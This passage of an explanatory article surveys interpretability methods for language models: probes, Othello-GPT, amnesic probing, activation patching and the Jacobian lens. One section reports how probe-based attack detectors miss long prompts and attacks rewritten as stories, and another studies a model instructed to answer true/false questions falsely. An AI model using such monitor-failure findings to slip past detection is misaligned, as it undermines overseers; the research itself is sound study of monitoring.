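Lugoloobi and colleagues may have found a milder case in a real model. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length, a linear probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.64 whether most of its five answers would be correct, and a non-linear probe reached 0.76. But a stronger probe doesn't always miss less. When the task was to predict the share of attempts that would succeed, the non-linear probe had a rank correlation of 0.11, against 0.40 for the linear one. Each share came from only five attempts, so the labels were noisy, and a more flexible probe fits noise more easily.

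Linear probes remain a sensible place to start. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that directions approximate some features well, but that transformers almost certainly don't encode every feature as a direction.

### Looking for the wrong variable

A linear probe can also fail because the network represents the same facts differently from how the researcher labels them. The best-known example is Othello-GPT. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained this small transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random games of Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs. The training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board, but the model still learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%.

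They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% they got wrong on an untrained copy of the network. A non-linear probe got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. They concluded that the network represented the board internally, but not in a simple linear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed only the labels. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe was right on 99.6% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 75% with the old ones.

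The linear probe fails for the same reason as in the XOR example. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. Colour is therefore an XOR of two facts, and a linear probe can read each fact but not their XOR. The linear probe for black and white was right about 75% of the time. A probe that recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of every disc would do about as well, because roughly half the squares are empty on average over a whole game.

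Nanda and colleagues also confirmed that the network uses these directions. When they pushed the activations towards "mine" to flip a disc, the network's predictions for the altered board averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the push. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) kept the "mine" and "yours" labels and showed that the separate probes for each square share a common structure, in which square and colour are distinct concepts.

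In this case, the probes targeted the wrong variable, but the large gap between the linear and the non-linear probe still showed that the information was there. Choosing better labels then made it easy to read.

### Information stored as magnitudes

Sometimes an ordinary non-linear probe also fails. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained recurrent networks to read up to nine random tokens and then repeat them. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a single running state. The tokens came from a set of 30, and the state contained between 48 and 1,024 numbers.

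The smallest networks stored a token's position in the size of its contribution to the state. In a simplified version, the state after three tokens is

$$h = x_1 + 0.4\,x_2 + 0.16\,x_3,$$

where each $x$ is the vector for a token. The first token dominates, so the network can identify and output it. It then subtracts that token, which leaves the second as the largest, and so on. Csordás and colleagues call these *onion representations*. A token has the same direction wherever it occurs in the sequence, so no direction stands for "the second token is c".

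| Probe for the whole sequence | 48 numbers | 64 numbers | 128 numbers | 1,024 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 1% | 31% | 99% |
| Ordinary non-linear | 2% | 4% | 55% | 100% |
| Peels off one token at a time | 92% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

The two smallest networks repeated at least 95% of sequences perfectly, and all their information about the sequence had to pass through that state. So when the first two probes failed, they had certainly missed information that was there. A researcher can seldom be this sure with a large language model, where information can usually reach the output by many routes.

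It's unclear how common such codes are. The larger networks had room for a separate set of directions for each position, and linear probes could read them. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large transformers might also use magnitudes, because they have to fit many features into relatively few numbers, but did not test this. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) ran linear probes on a similar task and found near-perfect accuracy for simple recurrent networks, but lower accuracy at some positions for gated ones, including the kind Csordás and colleagues studied.

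### The wrong layer or position

A probe can also fail because it is trained on activations from the wrong layer or token position. In Othello-GPT, the non-linear probe for black and white got 11.3% of squares wrong after the first layer and 1.7% after the seventh. A researcher can guard against choosing the wrong layer by trying every one. Finding the right position is harder when the information appears at a few positions that vary from one prompt to the next.

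Kramár and colleagues ran into this problem with long prompts. Their simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores,

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$. Suppose each token of a 100-token attack scores 10 and every other token scores −1. In a 200-token prompt, the average is 4.5, and the probe detects the attack. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The table compares this probe with others that Kramár and colleagues trained only on short prompts.

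| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted towards relevant tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The activations for the attack were present in every case, but averaging diluted them. Using only the highest-scoring tokens fixed the misses but raised more false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has many tokens and any one of them might look suspicious. Averaging over short windows was a good compromise. Training the weighted-average probe on long prompts also worked, reducing its miss rate on them to 1.3%, but training took 22 times as much compute.

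### New kinds of input

Probes can also fail when new data differs from their training data in ways other than length. The plain-average probe missed 70% of short attacks that used known tricks for getting past safeguards. The ten-token probe missed 2% of these, but it missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for how well someone writes in a foreign language did 37.9% worse on new collections of texts, probably because they relied on the language and topic.

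Probes for truth have had a similar problem. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier ones failed on changes as simple as negation, and therefore prioritises how well a probe works on new data. Such failures could happen if a model has one direction for "true" and another for "true XOR negated". The two always agree on statements without negations, so training data made up of such statements can't show which one a probe has learned. On negated statements they give opposite answers. *Compressed Computation* (2025) found such XOR directions in a small network, but reading them took weights of up to 13, compared with 4 for the plain feature. A penalty on large weights should therefore usually make a probe learn the plain feature.

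Some probes work well on kinds of data they were not trained on. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes to detect whether a sentence is grammatical, then tested them on kinds of error not in their training data. Excluding the cases where a probe had trained on the same kind of error lowered the proportion of successful probes by only about 2% to 4% on average. Accuracy was still 7% to 14% higher on familiar kinds of error, so testing only on those would have overstated the probes' accuracy on new ones. Further training of the model can also make a probe unreliable.

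### How strong should a probe be?

A stronger probe can read information encoded in more ways, but it is also more likely to learn to do the task on its own. Neuroscientists call the extreme case "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from the signals in the eye, but that would not mean the retina recognises objects.

Much of the debate over how complex a probe should be dates from 2019 to 2021. Hewitt and Liang favoured selective probes, which in their experiments were mostly linear or very small. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that control tasks don't resemble language, because the best way to solve them is pure memorisation. According to Belinkov, the paper held that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a model has. That makes sense if the only worry is missing information.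 But the raw input always contains at least as much information as any layer, so a probe of unlimited complexity can't show what the network has done with that input.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring a probe's effort as well as its accuracy, by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Two probes may be equally accurate, but the one that had to memorise arbitrary labels needs a longer message. Message length is therefore more informative than accuracy alone, though it still depends on which probes the researcher tries.

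Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, draw on neuroscience to argue that the right strength for a probe depends on the researcher's goal. A researcher can use a probe of any strength to test whether a property is predictable from the activations. The probe should have a specific form if the goal is to test whether the network organises information in that form, and simple forms are the most interesting. The probe should imitate what later layers can do if the goal is to test whether those layers could use the information. Many neuroscientists choose linear probes for this last purpose, but Ivanova and colleagues point out that most steps between a network's layers are non-linear, so a linear probe can underestimate what the network can use.

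This is the most useful advice for someone worried about misses, because it allows a strong probe for searching and a simpler one for explaining. The strong probe still needs a control, which in the Othello study was an untrained network. The non-linear probe got about 26% of squares wrong on that network, hardly better than the linear one, so it was not computing the board itself. Its success on the trained network was therefore good evidence that training had produced something a linear probe for black and white could not detect. Testing whether the network uses what a probe finds requires an intervention such as amnesic probing, which removes that information.

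## Testing by intervention whether information is used

A researcher can test whether a model uses the information a probe detects by deleting one direction from the model's activations, erasing everything a linear probe could detect about a property, or replacing part of an activation with its value from another input. Each method can miss information the model uses or make unused information look used.

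### Deleting one direction

To delete several directions from an activation $h$ at once, the researcher puts perpendicular unit vectors that span them into the columns of a matrix $B$ and computes

$$h' = (I - BB^\top)\,h .$$

The result has no component along the deleted directions and is otherwise unchanged. For a single unit vector $w$, this is the ablation formula from the first section, $h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$.

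The effect of a deletion depends on the angle between the deleted direction and the one the model reads. Suppose a property adds $s\,m$ to the activation, where $m$ is a unit vector and $s$ is 1 when the property is present and −1 when it is absent. Later layers read $m \cdot h$, but the probe reads a direction $w$ that lies 80 degrees from $m$. The cosine of 80 degrees is about 0.174, so the probe sees only 17% of the signal. If the noise along $w$ has a standard deviation of 0.05, that is still plenty, and the probe is right 99.97% of the time. Leaving the noise aside, the signal that reaches the later layers after the researcher deletes $w$ is

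$$m \cdot h' = s - s\cos^2 80^\circ \approx 0.97\,s .$$

Suppose a deletion removes only 3% of the signal for a property, and the model answers as before. The researcher would conclude that the model does not use the property, even though its answer depends entirely on it.

Training can produce such a probe when the noise is stronger along some directions than others, because the probe learns to avoid the noisy directions even if the model uses them. Cancelling the signal by pushing harder along $w$ would require moving the activation by 5.8 times the size of the signal, which would probably put it far outside the range the model normally produces. It is better to train a second probe after the deletion, as *Refit the Probe* proposes. More than 98% of the signal's length is still there, so the new probe will find it, and the researcher can delete its direction too.

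### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned this into a general test in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until a probe was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. They applied this procedure, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), to the final activations of the language model BERT, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Without any deletion, it was right 94% of the time.

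| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions deleted | Right words after erasure | Right words after deleting as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

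The probe could detect where phrases start, but erasing this information did no harm. Erasing part-of-speech information did far more harm than deleting random directions, so general damage can't explain the loss. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because erasing them removed 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations, and the model can do very little after losing that many directions of any kind.

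Erasure can also remove other information that correlates with the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from BERT, then gave it the correct part of speech as an extra input and retrained its output layer. Accuracy rose to 97.3%, which suggests that the missing part of speech accounted for the drop in accuracy. After they erased grammatical relations, the same treatment restored accuracy to only 73.8%.

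BERT's errors also suggest that it used parts of speech to narrow down its choice of word. In a version of the experiment that hid the word BERT had to predict, erasing part-of-speech information made it predict "rotate", "say" and "final" instead of "and", "of" and "a". Its accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Losing this information should reduce accuracy more on determiners, because there are far fewer of them to choose from.

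The finding that BERT does not use phrase boundaries applies only to the experiments in the table, where BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random deletions lowered it to 57.3%. The effect is small, but it suggests that BERT does use phrase boundaries when it cannot see the word.

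The choice of layer also matters. When the word was hidden from BERT, erasing part-of-speech information did some of its greatest harm around the third layer, although probes could read that information accurately only towards the last layers. A researcher who chose the layer by probe accuracy could have overlooked the early one. Erased information can also return. When BERT could see the word, erasing part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 percentage points. INLP removes only what a linear probe can read, and later layers can apparently rebuild the property from what is left.

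A model can use information even when a linear probe for it does no better than chance. Elazar and colleagues wrote that if a probe does no better than chance, the information "cannot be used by the model", but the XOR example from the previous section shows otherwise. A trained linear probe can only guess there, so INLP would stop without deleting anything, even if every output depended on the property. Amnesic probing therefore tests only whether a model uses information that the probe has detected.

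### Checking the erasure itself

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well interventions do what researchers intend. BERT had to predict "lock" or "locks" in sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door". The intervention was supposed to change whether the activation encoded a singular or plural subject without changing information about the nearer noun, "keys". To check this, the researchers trained separate probes on fresh data and applied them to the altered activations.

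An intervention is *complete* if the checking probe gives the intended answer about the subject, and *selective* if its answer about the other noun stays the same. When the aim is to erase a property with two values, and the checking probe gives one of them probability $p$, then

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - 2\,\lvert p - 0.5\rvert .$$

A perfect erasure leaves the checking probe at 50%. The researchers also tested methods that reverse the property, so that a singular subject becomes plural. For these methods, completeness is the probability the checking probe assigns to the new value.

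| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Erases with linear probes | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE | Erases with an optimised set of directions | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | Reverses with linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | Reverses with a non-linear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 |

INLP's score of 0.33 means the checking probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average. AlterRep used the same linear probes as INLP but moved each activation to the opposite side of the probes' dividing lines. BERT normally chose the right verb 98.6% of the time, but at most settings this intervention made it choose the wrong one almost every time.

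The checking probes may account for some of INLP's poor score. English has no sentence whose subject is neither singular nor plural, so the probes were not trained on activations like the ones INLP produced. Reversing the number gives an activation closer to that of a real sentence about "boys". BERT's later layers were not trained on activations like INLP's either, which is a good reason to prefer reversal to erasure when a property has a natural opposite. Non-linear reversals gave the best balance of completeness and selectivity in the first nine of BERT's twelve layers, and AlterRep did so in the last three.

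Mean projection and LEACE are better methods of erasure than INLP. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the amnesic test and found that in two cases out of three, deleting random directions harmed the model more than INLP did. Mean projection deletes the directions that separate the classes' average activations, and LEACE makes the smallest change that leaves those averages equal. Both delete far fewer directions than INLP usually does, and neither did less harm than the random deletions.

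Deleting a random direction is sometimes too weak a comparison, because it usually removes less of the activation than deleting a chosen one. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* reports an experiment on Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images. Deleting the direction between the model's average text and image representations lowered accuracy on written navigation problems by 27.6 percentage points but raised it by 5.6 on logical expressions. A further comparison, over the first eight layers, used control directions that removed an equal amount of the activation. Deleting the chosen direction lowered accuracy on spatial tasks by 15.2 points more than on logical ones. For the controls the difference was −1.9 points, so the amount removed doesn't explain the effect.

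### Replacing a value with one from another input

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda illustrate replacement with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves one component's activation, then runs the model on the second prompt, replacing that component's activation with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

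When the researcher replaces a component's whole activation, no probe is needed, only two inputs that differ in the property. This makes replacement one of the few tests that can detect information no probe has found, as Huang and Chang's transplants did in the network that counts shapes. It doesn't identify which part of the activation holds the information. To narrow that down, the researcher can replace only the component along a unit vector $v$:

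$$h_B' = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v ,$$

where $h_A$ is the saved activation and $h_B$ is the one from the second run.

A related method subtracts the direction for one value and adds the direction for another, as in the swap of "Spanish" for "French". Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) used it in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* to compare what they could decode with what they could change. For each of four models, they estimated directions for facts such as "part of France" in five subject areas: places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They tested whether the directions identified the right category for new items, then whether a swap made the model prefer the new category. For example, swapping the direction for France with the one for Germany should make the model rank Germany above France after "Paris is part of".

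| Model | Decoding, average of five areas | Successful swaps, average | Decoding, organisms | Successful swaps, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85% | 57% | 90% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 49% | 75% | 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82% | 41% | 81% | 35% |
| Qwen3 14B | 78% | 30% | 80% | 12% |

Decoding worked about equally well in Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, but swaps for organisms succeeded less than a quarter as often in Qwen, a difference that could not have been predicted from the decoding scores alone. Directions estimated in one subject area often still decoded categories in another, but swaps using those directions usually failed there.

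Qwen3 14B may still use categories of organisms. The tested directions could lie at a wide angle to the ones it uses, as in the 80-degree example. The choice of method affected the results for Llama 3.1 8B, where directions from an ordinary linear classifier changed the answer 35% of the time and Sakata and colleagues' own directions did so 56% of the time. Random changes of the same size changed the answer only 0.14% of the time, so success is much easier to interpret than failure.

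Researchers can also check whether changing one fact changes the facts that follow from it. After the researchers changed Tiberias's country from Israel to Morocco in Llama 3.1 8B, the model also ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia as the city's region and Africa above Asia as its continent. Of all the edits that should have moved a place to a new continent, 63% did. This is better evidence that the model uses the information than a change in one word, because an edit that only made the word "Morocco" more likely wouldn't necessarily affect the continent.

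### Taking a truth probe apart

The first section described how Tiwari and colleagues split a truth probe into sparse-autoencoder directions to see which ones affect the model's answers. In their tests, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct was under instructions to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. If direction $d_i$ has strength $f_i$ in an activation, the probe's output is approximately

$$w\cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i).$$

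The size of $w\cdot d_i$ measures how closely a direction aligns with the probe. Only 12 of the 100 most aligned directions were also among the 100 to which the answer was most sensitive, but chance would give fewer than one.

Deleting 54 of the shared directions, which ranked high on both lists, flipped 27% of answers, the highest figure reported earlier. The shared directions have a smaller advantage when each group has 16 directions.

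| What the researchers deleted | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 directions that contribute most to the probe's output | 17.6% |
| 16 shared directions | 12.1% |
| 16 directions most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 directions to which the answer is most sensitive | 5.4% |
| 16 random directions | 0.8% |

The first row shows that the model does use the probe's direction. The weak results came from choosing parts of it by alignment alone, which ignores whether a direction is active on the inputs. Taking activity into account, as in the second row, flips almost three times as many answers as alignment alone. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) had found something similar in four image networks. Probes did best on units that responded very differently to one class of image than to others, but deleting such units did serious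 damage mainly when they were also highly active.

Deleting a whole set of directions can have a smaller effect than deleting part of it, because some of the effects cancel out. As Tiwari and colleagues deleted more of the shared directions, the share of flipped answers rose to 31% with 96 directions and then fell to 10% with all 126, because the last 30 pushed the answer the other way.

Deleting the directions did not make the model honest either. Removing 16 shared directions flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and lowered accuracy from 40% to 33%. The directions seem to carry evidence for answering "True", and without it the model answers "False" more often, whether or not that is correct.

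### Backups, and a dispute about monkeys

A deletion can also have little effect because another part of the model takes over. The best-known case comes from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completing sentences such as one in which Mary and John go shopping and John gives some milk to someone. The model has to supply the name "Mary". Researchers who traced how it does this found components that copy the right name to the output, and others, which they named backup name movers, that behave similarly. Makelov and colleagues note that such backups may be inactive until an intervention changes the component they stand in for. Deleting the main component then does little harm, and a researcher can wrongly conclude that it was unimportant.

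Some models may keep several copies of the same information. In Emu3, the study of text and images found that deletions in either the early or the late layers harmed almost the same tasks, which suggests that both sets of layers hold the same spatial information.

Neuroscientists have long argued about the same problem. When monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, experimenters can predict the choice from neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). Many researchers therefore thought that LIP helped make the decision. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (2016), Leor Katz and colleagues silenced LIP with a drug, and the monkeys' choices barely changed. Silencing area MT, which responds to the motion itself, made the monkeys much worse at the task, so the method could detect an effect. The decision seemed not to depend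 on LIP, even though it could be decoded from there.

In 2019, Yang Zhou and David Freedman reported that silencing LIP did impair decisions, especially when the moving dots, rather than the targets for the monkey's response, appeared in the part of the visual field that LIP covers. In 2022, Danique Jeurissen and colleagues silenced LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys. This clearly biased the monkeys' choices, but the bias faded within and across sessions even though the neurons were still silent. Averaging over whole sessions could therefore hide a real effect.

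The dispute suggests that a deletion without effect should count as only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, until the researcher has looked for compensation. This is easier in a language model than in a monkey because the model's weights stay fixed during the test, so it can't learn to compensate between sessions. Its later layers can still compensate within a single run. The researcher can check for this by holding the suspected backups at their values from the ordinary run, or by deleting them together with the main component, but both checks miss backups that nobody suspects.

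### Effects that the model would not produce by itself

An intervention can also put the model into a state that no input would produce. It may then use a direction that it normally doesn't. Makelov and colleagues show how this can happen with a network of three hidden units. For an input $x$, the hidden activation is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x .$$

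The first unit does not affect the output. The second could, but it is always zero, so the network passes its input to the output through the third.

Now suppose the researcher replaces the component along $v = \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}, 0\right)$ in a run with $x = 1$, using its value from a run with $x = 5$. The activation changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The two runs differ in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, but the replacement adds half of that difference to the second unit, which does. The result could be mistaken for evidence that the network stores its input along $v$, although $v$ doesn't involve the third unit.

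They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the sentences about Mary and John. An optimisation method searched one layer for a direction whose replacement would make the model prefer the wrong name. Replacing the best one reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of this direction that cannot affect later layers, the reduction was only 13.5%. Replacing the layer's entire activation made the preference for the right name slightly stronger, by 8%. By contrast, a direction in the residual stream passed all three tests, with reductions of 140.7%, 127.5% and 123.6%. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

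Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal, would also fail the test of removing the ineffective part. In their calculation, replacing the third unit gives the correct output of 5, but replacing only the effective part of its direction gives 1.8.

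That calculation is less damaging than it seems, because it leaves the shortened direction at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues define the replacement using a unit vector. With a unit vector the output is 5, so the third unit passes the test. But the misleading direction $v$ then passes too, because a network with a single output responds to only one direction, and the part of either vector that affects the output lies along it. The small network shows how the problem arises but is too simple to show whether the test detects it.

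Wu and colleagues' objection to the experiment on GPT-2 is stronger. The misleading direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to this answer, so a component that consistently removes almost half of the preference still matters. Both sides accept that the roles of the three units depend on the axes used to describe the hidden layer.

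The comparison with the whole layer is the most useful part of this exchange for learning what a model uses on ordinary inputs. If replacing one direction changes the answer but replacing the entire activation does not, then either the layer's contributions normally cancel out or the intervention has created a route that the model wasn't using. In both cases, the effect of replacing the single direction doesn't reliably show what the layer normally does.

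### Mappings that fit any algorithm

The methods so far look for information along directions, but the previous section showed that networks sometimes store it in other ways. A natural response is to allow non-linear interventions. The researcher proposes an algorithm that the model might follow and trains a reversible mapping from activations to the algorithm's variables. The researcher then changes one variable, converts the result back into an activation and checks whether the model's output matches the algorithm's output after the same change.

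Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is trivial if the mapping can take any form. Under their assumptions, some mapping makes any network match any algorithm for the task perfectly. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output, and that the network solves the task. Given the first two, an unrestricted mapping can identify the exact input from the activation, compute the algorithm's answer and select an activation that makes the network give that answer. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

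The proof shows only that such a mapping exists, but the paper's experiments suggest that one can also be found in practice from limited data. The experiments tested whether language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters use a variable for the order of the names in sentences like the one about Mary and John. With a sufficiently complex mapping, the outputs matched the proposed algorithm on 100% of test cases, even in models with random weights that couldn't do the task. A linear mapping came close to a perfect match only in fully trained models.

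This problem parallels the dispute over how strong a probe should be, and the same control helps. If a mapping works equally well on an untrained copy of the network, its success is not evidence of what the network learned. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler mappings were enough as training went on, so the complexity a mapping needs is also informative.

Linear interventions avoid the triviality but can miss information stored in a non-linear form. It is unclear how much they miss in large language models. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet shown that a pretrained large language model uses a variable stored this way. Such variables may be rare, but researchers have mostly searched with linear tools, which would not find them.

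## Information a language model uses but does not put into words

A researcher has to choose a property before training a probe for it or erasing it. The *Jacobian lens*, which was used in the Spanish and line-width examples in the first section, does not require this choice because it lists whatever words an activation makes a model more likely to produce. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found that some information appears in the lens and contributes to the model's answers to questions, while other information influences the model's output without appearing in the lens.

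### From an activation to a list of words

Suppose a researcher adds a small vector $\delta$ to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The remaining layers carry the change forward to the final layer, at the same position and at later ones. For a small $\delta$, the final activation at position $t'$ changes by approximately

$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta .$$

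The fraction is a matrix called the Jacobian. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final activation changes with one number in the earlier activation. The model multiplies its final activation by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, so the researcher can also calculate how $\delta$ changes each token's score.

The Jacobian for a single prompt is hard to interpret. When the prompt asks about the legs of the animal that spins webs, a push towards "spider" might mainly raise the score of "8". In most other texts, the same push would make the word "spider" more likely at some later point. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to isolate this general tendency, so they averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, and over all positions $t$ and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

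$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

To read an activation $h$, they compute

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big),$$

where norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that sum to 1. The tokens with the highest proportions make up the readout. Each token also has a *lens direction*, which is its row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$.

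An older method, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ directly to the middle layers, as if $J_\ell$ were the identity. Another, the tuned lens, uses a map trained to predict the model's final output. The three lenses gave different readouts on a prompt that the model completed with "red" after an intermediate step, "Mars". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed only fragments such as "vah" in the earlier layers, and "Mars" and "red" in the later ones. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, on a scale where 100 is the last layer, and skipped "Mars".

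However, opposite effects cancel out when averaged, as they do with prompt edits, so the lens cannot show a direction that raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half.

### The J-space and the swap

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so some weighted sum of lens directions will match almost any activation. To avoid counting everything as expressible in words, Gurnee and colleagues allow only sums of a few lens directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The *J-space* is the set of all points that such sums can reach:

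$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0,\quad |S| \le k,$$

where $v_i$ is the lens direction for token $i$, $S$ is the chosen set of tokens and $k$ is the limit on its size. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in this set, and the remainder is whatever is left over. The J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations of any layer.

To swap one concept for another, the researcher puts the two lens directions into the columns of a matrix, $V = [v_s\; v_t]$, and finds how much of each the activation contains, $c = V^\dagger h$. Here $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which takes account of any overlap between the two directions. The new activation is

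$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. Suppose $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (2.6, 0.8, 5)$. Then $h$ contains 2 units of $v_s$ and 1 of $v_t$, so $c = (2, 1)$. After the swap, it contains 1 unit of $v_s$ and 2 of $v_t$, which gives $h' = (2.2, 1.6, 5)$. The third number stays the same because neither direction involves it. The formula also shows that if both entries of $c$ are close to zero, the swap does almost nothing.

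### The language of a passage

Gurnee and colleagues tested eight passages across several languages, including the Spanish passage from the first section. Every task depended on knowing which language the passage was in. In each task, they swapped the lens direction for the true language with that of another language.

| Task | Ordinary output | Output after swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
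| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Say whether the passage changes language, when it contains a French sentence | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

Across the eight passages, the swap changed the answers on nearly every trial for the tasks in the first four rows but had little effect on the last two tasks. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often for all the tasks, so the readout alone could not have shown which tasks the model used it for.

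The swap covered only the question's tokens, so the model could still use the unchanged activations for the passage when it continued the text. The experiment does not show what the model used instead of the altered copy.

### The length of a line

The line-width example in the first section was one of eleven passages. Earlier research had found that language models count the characters in a line, as the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this count appears in the lens during three tasks: continuing the passage, stating the number of characters in a line, and giving the first letter of that number.

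The model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every passage. Number words were almost absent from the lens while it was only continuing the text. In the passage with 46 characters per line, they appeared at twenty positions when the model had to give the count, and at more when it had to give the count's first letter. The model answered "F" for the first letter, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties changed its answer to "S". That task never required the model to output a number, so the number words did not appear in the lens merely because the model was about to output one.

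The same swap did not move the line breaks, but it probably had little to exchange, because number words were missing from the top of the readout during that task. The stronger evidence is that the model broke its lines correctly without those words in the readout. It must have held the count in some form that the lens directions for numbers do not capture.

### The same property in another form

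In an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, a model used the grammar of a passage to answer two questions, but the relevant grammatical term appeared in the lens for only one of them. The next word of the passage had to be an adjective. When they asked for that word, the model answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. When they asked what part of speech the word would be, "adjective" and related tokens appeared at three positions in the same passage.

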